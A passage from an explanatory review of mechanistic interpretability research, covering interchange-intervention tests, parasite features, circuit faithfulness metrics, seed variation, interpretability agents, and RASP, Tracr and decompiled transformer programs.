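4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in principle for models with large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

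The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In outline:

1. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. The map re-encodes the activations so that each coordinate, by itself, identifies the whole activation. There are enough real numbers to give every activation a different label in every coordinate.
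3. A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. If no ordinary input produces this combination, the map can translate it back into any activation not already in use.
4. The builder of the map picks an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption there is always one available.

For example, suppose the test swaps Number from "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" into "Today the key to the cabinets". The mixed coordinates identify both sentences, so the map's builder can look up the algorithm's answer, "are", and assign the mixture to any activation that produces "are". The map then contains all the grammar, and the network only has to be able to output the word.

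### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. For the name task, they tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. This variable resembles the position signal other researchers had found in GPT-2 small. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task.

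With these maps, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, even though such models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. The scores of linear maps instead rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

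In another experiment, the researchers trained the networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one was correct. The task was to compute a logical formula that can be written in two equivalent ways. One version works out "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other works out "A or C", then checks whether both that and B are true. The table gives the IIA in the layer where the researchers had placed the variables.

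| Network trained to use | Linear map, correct rule | Linear map, other rule | Non-linear map, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | close to 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the correct rule in both networks, but non-linear maps did not distinguish between the rules. Non-linear maps also obscured where the variables were. In the task of matching pairs of objects, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

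These results favour linear maps, but models may encode some variables in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps may miss such variables, while unrestricted maps find every algorithm in every network. Researchers who used probes never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe could be. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results on the name task are more believable, but say that they cannot justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

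### Feminine subjects and plural verbs

Linear maps have a milder form of the same problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that no speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1b doesn't follow it either, since it prefers a singular verb after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". But one direction in its activations separates the two sentences by gender, and another changes the number of the verb. A linear map can join these directions, so that the gender of the source sentence controls the verb in the base sentence.

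Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case, in which later layers ignore one of the two directions, and the other is normally inactive. More generally, the model may use both directions, as long as it does not use the first to set the second. For example, Pythia-1b needs gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are".

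The mathematics is short. With any invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate replaces h_b with

h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] × w

where r is the direction from which the swap reads and w is the direction to which it writes. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other linear maps only require r · w = 1. Let g be the direction that separates the genders and n the one that steers the verb, and suppose they are at right angles. Choosing r = g and w = g + λn satisfies the condition. The swap then measures the difference in gender and adds λ times that difference to the verb direction.

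Sutter and colleagues proved that this always works if the two groups of sentences are far enough apart along g relative to the spread within each group. A large enough λ then changes the verb when the genders differ and leaves it unchanged when they match. A rotation can also join two unrelated directions, but it cannot amplify the difference between the groups, so they must start further apart.

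The researchers used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which could also stretch two of the coordinates after rotating the activations. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1b, these maps moved the model strongly towards the absurd rule's verb across many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17 with the more flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were about 12 with the more flexible map and 13 with a rotation, so restricting the map to rotations did not weaken the effect there. These ratios do not measure how often the preferred verb changed.

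Nobody would adopt this rule as an explanation, because it mispredicts the model's ordinary answers to feminine subjects. A parasite feature is much harder to spot when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

### The carry in two-digit addition

*MIB* includes the hypothesis that Llama-3.1 8B adds by the school method of carrying, with a variable that records whether there is a carry. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 + 11 does not. If the hypothesis is correct, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

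Llama gets more than 99% of these sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a subspace where the swaps worked, most reliably in layer 20. They trained the map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. Taken alone, this result would suggest that Llama carries the one, in a form slightly too complicated for a rotation to find.

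They then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the one the map found may matter very slightly. But if the ones digits are random, about 45% of sums involve a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should do far worse.

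The layout of the subspace was also evidence against the model using a carry. The researchers moved activations to points all over the subspace and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed in position along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten. So the direction that separates the two kinds of sum does not itself change the answer. In the same kind of plot for ordinary verb agreement in Pythia-1b, by contrast, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals.

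The most telling result came when the researchers trained maps to make the carry shift the answer by each whole number from one to nine, instead of by ten. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. With the map that makes the carry add three, removing the carry changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 88. No method of addition does this, yet the map passes the test. Success with ten is therefore very weak evidence that Llama uses the carry.

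Llama may still have a carry variable. The follow-up tests examined only one subspace in one layer, and Sutter and colleagues note that the model might represent the carry non-linearly.

### Safeguards and their limits

Restricting the map is the simplest protection. It worked well on the logical formula, where the researchers knew the correct rule, but the absurd gender rule in GPT-2 medium shows that even rotations can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and using a linear one where there is reason to expect that the model encodes the variable linearly.

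Testing on new inputs catches maps that work like lookup tables only if the inputs don't repeat what the map could have memorized. The main experiment on the name task used new test sentences with the same names as in training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with a separate set of names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained Pythia-410M. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a linear one.

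Testing on new inputs does not reveal parasite features, because the directions involved are real and apply to new words too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed this by having Llama label the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. They trained a map for a rule under which entertainment is positive and food is negative, whatever the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives that were not used to train the map, swaps between the two categories multiplied the odds of the rule's label by an average of 37. The Alpaca alignments also transferred to new price ranges, which makes memorisation unlikely but, for the same reason, does not rule out a parasite feature.

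Another safeguard is to disturb what the explanation leaves out, which Méloux and colleagues found essential in their simulated systems. In six further tests with well-hidden faults, IIA detected two of the faults, and a measure that added this disturbance detected all six. Such a disturbance would also expose the false direction in the toy network, where changing the supposedly irrelevant third unit changes the output. The safeguard is harder to apply to Llama's sums, because the algorithm needs the rest of the activation to hold the digits. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently contrived map can still pass.

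Deletion tests check whether the model depends on what the search found. A small drop in accuracy suggests that it does not, though other components may have compensated, as the backup heads do in the name task. A large drop is also hard to interpret. Deleting the false direction from the toy network changes its units from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as if the network depended on that direction. But deleting the first two units entirely leaves the output at 1. Researchers therefore need to delete the separating and steering directions together, as they did in Llama. Even then, accuracy may fall because the model uses the steering direction for something else.

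Plotting the two directions requires a map with few enough dimensions to draw. A right angle between them suggests that they are unrelated, but directions at other angles can be unrelated too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues have no complete definition of "unrelated". For gender and number, they rely partly on knowing that English grammar treats the two separately.

Control algorithms avoid some of these difficulties. The researcher runs the same search, with the same kind of map and the same amount of data, for a rule that the model cannot be using, or on a model with random weights. If the control scores about as well as the real hypothesis, the score is no evidence for the hypothesis. If the control scores worse, the result is less decisive, because its directions may simply be harder to join. The control should therefore resemble the hypothesis closely, as the carry worth three resembles the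 carry worth ten.

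## How far the answer depends on the investigator and the training run

Control algorithms help researchers notice when a test is too easy to pass. Even with a good test, another careful researcher might have found a different explanation, in which case part of the reported mechanism comes from the method. The explanation also might not hold for a copy of the model trained from a different random seed, which sets the starting values of its parameters. Researchers would then have to study each newly trained model afresh to predict what it computes.

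### Choices that change a circuit's score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task reached 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit with other reasonable versions of the test. Some scores were above 100%, and others were below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

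| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Single connections between components | Much higher |
| Replacement activations | Averages | Values from one other prompt | Lower |
| Token positions | Each head counts only at certain positions | Each head counts everywhere | Lower |
| Prompts used for the averages | About seven per template | More | Higher |
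| Order of calculation | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis is to ablate all other connections and keep the positions separate. That test gave a median well above 100%.

Averaging before dividing can give a very different result from averaging after, because some prompts have a very small logit difference. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual percentages in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to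 50 percentage points.

Some of these choices affect which circuit counts as correct, as well as the score. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same in every prompt. Resampling preserves that information, so a circuit can leave the connection out. Setting activations to zero (zero ablation) removes the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct one, and three automatic search methods based on resampling seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under resampling as the standard instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

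Similarly, in the name task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests for a circuit that doesn't need to include it. Two researchers who disagree about such a circuit may therefore both be right. The choice of the order of calculation can't be justified in this way, yet it also changes the score a great deal. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

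The circuit a researcher finds also depends on which prompts they happen to sample and on the cut-off they use for including a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore treats a circuit as a product of both the model and the estimation procedure, and notes that researchers rarely report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

### Two search methods, two circuits

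In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two automatic methods for finding circuits on six tasks, including the name task, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The methods were EAP-IG and RelP, which traces a relevance score backwards through the layers. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

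The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. So changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Li and Subramani also asked whether a task's circuit is consistent across prompts and specific to that task. The table gives the EAP-IG results, and the RelP results show the same contrast.

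| Circuit made of | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components stay consistent across prompts but differ little between tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but they change from prompt to prompt. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing several whole MLP layers would probably harm performance on most tasks, whatever algorithms the model uses.

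Shared components are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The earlier comparison of the name task and the coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium also had experimental support, because adjusting four heads changed the model's answers as the account predicted.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies trained networks small enough to make this possible. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several short algorithms can compute this, including one that checks that A or B is 1 but not both, and another that checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

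The researchers first tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that gave all the right answers. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If a researcher counts activations above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "A or B", but with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes "A and B". The test accepts both interpretations as long as the later neurons also have a consistent interpretation.

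The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network. They tried two of the 56 formulas they had listed for "exclusive or". Both passed every interchange intervention, with a total of 159 different ways of matching variables to neurons.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

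These counts exaggerate the practical problem somewhat. The same algorithm in two sets of neurons counts as two explanations, but that distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. The circuits also passed only a weak test, which didn't require them to respond to damage as the full network does. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test and involve two different algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

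Language models might have fewer explanations per task because they are trained on many tasks at once. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to prevent multiple explanations.

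### Whether one explanation is necessary

The same researchers suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and predict the same results.

This is a good reply as long as the rival explanations keep agreeing. The two formulations of mechanics always agree, but rival algorithms for a language model may agree only on the prompts tested so far. For example, the three-step rule and the rule about the subject agree on the original name templates. Anyone who uses such a rule to predict a model's behavior has to find out where the alternatives disagree.

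Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose grouping explanations instead of choosing among them. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their procedure is roughly as follows:

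1. For each model, alter components outside its circuit for the task. This produces variants that should still use the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this n times for both models, and let s be the number of times that a model is closer to its own variant.

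The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

There are 2n comparisons in all. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If the models are closer to their own variants in only half of the comparisons, the comparisons cannot distinguish the models and the congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

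On the name task, average congruity was 0.73 within one of the two model families (GPT-2 and Pythia) and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. But the families also differ in design and training data, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. A misidentified circuit would also be a problem, because the procedure relies on the circuit to decide which components are safe to alter.

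### One task, six trained models

Comparing models that differ only in their random seed is cleaner. For GPT-2 small and the five such models mentioned earlier, He and colleagues identified the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the name task. They took two prompts that differ only in which name repeats, so the correct answer is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. They then replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. The swap succeeded if the model now preferred the other prompt's answer.

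The researchers tried all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, to make sure they had not missed a smaller set.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
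| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. This model may need a third head for reasons other than its seed, because OpenAI trained it separately and it scales attention scores differently from the other five. Those five all need two heads at the 90% threshold, but two of them need three at 95%. The number can also change during training. In the model with seed 21, the number at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two while task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

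The six models may use the same algorithm despite the differences in the table, and the three-step rule could describe them all equally well. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so their labels should differ between models. In all five seed models, the pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, so these models may divide the work in a similar way. However, a prediction about which heads, or how many, someone has to change to switch the answer clearly doesn't transfer from one model to another.

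### How many interventions a claim needs

Researchers usually test only a sample of prompts, so a set of heads may appear to pass a threshold by luck. He et al. simulated the common practice of trying every candidate set on the same prompts and reporting success if any set passes. They set thresholds half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so every report of success was false. These false reports occurred 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

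They also proved a lower bound on the number of interventions needed to establish a claim reliably. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. Then

average number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) / D

where D measures how much information one intervention gives, on average, for telling the real model apart from the most similar model for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough. For the claim that a set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold t, when its true success rate is p,

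D = p log(p/t) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − t))

In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.53% of the time. For the claim that some set of three succeeds more than 90.03% of the time, D is about 0.000141. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is 3.00, and the bound is about 21,200 interventions. The procedure used by He and colleagues needed a median of 98,648, partly because it has to find the right set among 470 candidates. Lowering the threshold to 86.53% reduced the bound to 397 and the median to 4,458. The number of interventions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate p and the threshold t, so a claim that is only just true takes very many interventions to confirm.

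The procedure also worked on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, the researchers wrote it down along with how much testing they expected it to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims. Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more testing, because it means ruling out every smaller set. At the 90% threshold, ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model and task.

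These guarantees protect only against sampling error. They apply to one kind of swap and one distribution of prompts, so a researcher who prefers another ablation would need to run a new test.

### Research agents and the published answers

Language models can now do some of the investigating. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent received a list of the components in a circuit and 20 prompts. It studied each component by looking at attention patterns, patching activations and reading off which words the component favours, using an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

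The researchers applied the agent to six published circuits, including those that predict names, later years and objects in boxes. They used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than Claude did when given a fixed set of results and no way to run experiments.

These scores are hard to interpret because the published accounts used to grade the agent may be wrong, and an agent that finds a mistake in them loses points. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, and the agent disagreed. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agent also found heads in the box-tracking circuit that did not consistently do what the original paper described. Several members of Haklay's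 team, including Prakash, had worked on that paper.

An agent can also match the published account without investigating. When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, almost exactly as Wang and colleagues had published them. For the box task, it reported no knowledge of the paper but guessed a similar algorithm. To test how much Claude relied on its experimental results, the researchers mixed them with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the name circuit changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then fell substantially. So Claude used the results, but memory may have helped when they were noisy.

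Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

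Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07 and varied considerably from run to run. On the coloured-objects circuit, the agent's best run scored 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the experts' groups. The low expert scores suggest that heads with the same published label are often not interchangeable. The score can help researchers choose among groupings, but it does not test the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

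## Small models whose program is known or can be extracted

Haklay and colleagues could not be sure that their agent was wrong when it disagreed with a published circuit, because nobody knows for certain how those language models work. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a small model that runs a program they chose. They can also train a small model on a task so simple that they may be able to extract the whole program it learns.

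### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences with one value for each token, starting with the tokens themselves and their positions. Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from the values there, as an MLP layer does. Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which produces something much like an attention pattern. For each position, aggregate then averages the values at the positions marked for it, as an attention head does with its value vectors.

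This program reverses a string:

target = length − indices − 1

flip = select(indices, target, ==)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

The first line is element-wise. On "hey", the program works as follows:

| Token | Index | Target | Position selected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 2 | 2 | y |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | e |
| y | 2 | 0 | 0 | h |

The program also has to compute the string's length. It averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/3 for "hey", and takes the reciprocal. Reversing a string therefore takes two rounds of attention, which require two layers.

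RASP can count how many positions each position selects. If every position selects all copies of its own token, the counts for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. In the name task, the counts from the same step would be 2 for John and 1 for Mary, so the three-step rule is easy to write in RASP. In the original version of RASP, a position can select later positions as well as earlier ones, which fits BERT better than GPT-2.

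Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, worked out how many layers and heads each program needs, and trained transformers of that size. The best models were more than 99.5% accurate on seven of the tasks. But their attention clearly matched the program on only one task, and partly matched it on reversal, where the models computed the length differently. The sorting program needs two layers, yet one-layer transformers averaged 99.0% accuracy. They seem to count how often each token occurs and then write the tokens out in order, which is possible because the alphabet is small.

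For three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the program's attention patterns. The models learned these patterns and scored above 99%. Transformers can evidently run such programs, but ordinary training often leads them to a different method.

### Models built to run a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. The compiler represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each element-wise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and places them in layers so that every operation comes after its inputs. Finally, it gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes the weight matrices. The tiny model that Miller and colleagues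 used to compare ablation methods was compiled this way, from a program that outputs the share of tokens that are "x".

Compiled models are unrealistic, since most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the map between the old dimensions and the new. A sorting model compressed this way stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers produced different outputs. The original marked each token's target position with a 1 in a list of zeros, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this limited training made the compiler's labels an unreliable record of how the model represented its variables.

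Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained models from scratch to follow a known program. The training rewards a model for three things:

1. It gives the right answers.
2. When the researchers swap the part assigned to a variable, the output changes as the program predicts.
3. When they swap a part assigned to no variable, the output stays the same.

Models trained without the third requirement reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though parts outside the supposed circuit also affected their answers. Sun and Toneva tested their score on networks with known algorithms, which they made using Gupta and colleagues' technique.

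The collection contains 85 models based on small RASP programs and one based on a simplified version of the name circuit. Since Gupta and colleagues knew which connections belonged to each circuit, they could check whether search methods ranked those connections above the others. They tested five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well, while a simpler relative of EAP-IG did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better.

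The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. Training them to perfection left very small gradients, which could handicap methods that rely on gradients. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuits affected the output, so even these circuits may be incomplete. Each model also runs only one algorithm. A method that fails on these models will probably fail on a language model too, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will work on one. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar.

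### Turning a trained model into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way and tried to extract a program from the weights. They were motivated by a conjecture associated with *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which defines a restricted version of RASP. The conjecture is that if a short program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. If the transformer handles longer inputs because it has learned such a program, it should be possible to find that program.

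The method begins by rewriting the whole model as a program. An attention head normally compares vectors whose individual dimensions have no obvious meaning. In the first layer, however, each vector is the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the position. Let t be a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the token, and let p do the same for the position. The head's score for attending from position i to position j then splits into four terms:

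score = tᵢᵀA tⱼ + tᵢᵀB pⱼ + pᵢᵀC tⱼ + pᵢᵀD pⱼ

A, B, C and D are products of the model's own weight matrices, but their rows and columns stand for tokens or positions. A researcher can look up in A how much the token "23" favours the token "6". For later layers, the method traces every route by which information about tokens and positions could have reached them. The resulting program reproduces the model exactly if a fixed linear step can replace each layer normalisation. Its aggregate operation takes a weighted average, as real attention does, instead of RASP's unweighted average.

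At this stage the program is far too long to read. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer gives 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues shorten it as follows:

1. They train a mask that cuts connections and puts constants in their place, while keeping the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. They fit the linear replacements for layer normalisation at the same time.
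2. They try to split each MLP operation into functions of one variable each, and to replace these with named operations such as "keep only the largest entry".
3. They try to replace each remaining matrix with a named one. For example, "k == q" attends to a matching value, and "k == q−1" to the position just before. If no named matrix works, they look for one with few non-zero entries, all of them whole numbers.

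To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first cut large groups of lines and expand only what is left. They count a program as successful if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. On tasks such as copying and sorting, the program and the model must predict the same token at every position where the model has to answer. On tasks where the model has to give every symbol that could come next, the two must agree on the whole set at every position. The models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the programs had to match them on inputs of up to 150.

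For both models that find the most frequent character, the program shrank to three lines. It averages the tokens to get each character's share of the string, uses the shares to set the logits, and applies the softmax.

### Programs for copying, sorting and matching brackets

One model learned to copy strings such as "14 23 6 9", in which no token repeats. Apart from special handling of the start and end, its program has two steps:

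1. At every position, record the token that came before.
2. Find the position whose recorded token is the same as the current token, and output the token at that position.

After writing 23, the model locates the position where it recorded 23, reads the 6 there, and writes 6. This is the induction mechanism familiar from larger models, but here an automatic method recovered it as a complete program. The program also shows that the tokens must be unique, because if 23 occurred twice, the second step would find two positions. Consistent with this, even the best model trained to copy strings with many repeats failed completely on strings of more than 100 tokens.

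The sorting model attends from the current number to larger ones, most strongly to the next one up, and an MLP step keeps only the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, attention spreads over many numbers, which causes the same MLP step to end the list.

Another model reads strings in which "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one, with at most four levels of nesting, and has to give all the symbols that could come next. Its program averages over the string, so it has each symbol's share but not its count. It solves this by comparing the shares with that of the start marker, which occurs exactly once:

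"a" may follow if share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(start)

"b" may follow if share(a) > share(b)

the string may end if share(a) = share(b)

Multiplying both sides by the length of the string turns every share into a count, so these are the correct rules for any length.

Many of the programs are harder to read. Named operations replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the final steps that set the logits, and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. A reader has to interpret the rest from tables of numbers or sample inputs.

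The programs are also not especially good at predicting the models' answers. On average they matched the models on 95% of inputs and were right on 95%, while most of the models were right almost every time. A correct program written by hand would often have predicted the answers better. But an extracted program comes from the model's weights, so it gives some information about the model's method. The 90% criterion does not test whether a program reproduces the model's rare mistakes.

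### Longer inputs and different training runs

The table compares models that perform almost equally well at the lengths they trained on, plus one trained to determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy up to 50 tokens | 51–100 | 101–150 | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy unique tokens | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
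| Copy unique tokens | 4 | 4 | 100% | 8.3% | 0% | No |
| Copy in reverse | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | Yes |
| Copy in reverse | 2 | 4 | 100% | 40.7% | 0% | No |
| Even number of 1s | 4 | 4 | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% | No |

Huang and colleagues found at least one model that generalised to longer inputs on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks. The method recovered programs for all eight tasks but not for the other three. They also trained models on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, like the nested brackets. Fourteen models generalised, and the method recovered programs from nine of them. It recovered none from the three that did not generalise.

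A failure to find a program does not prove that there isn't one. The method has to replace a model's layer normalisation, and the five generalising models without programs needed the original. When a model fails on long inputs, the program also has to match its wrong answers, which may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated part of the extraction on short inputs only, for six models that were nearly perfect on those. Three passed the test this time, but the other three still failed badly. A program that matches only on short inputs would not help predict the model's errors on long ones.

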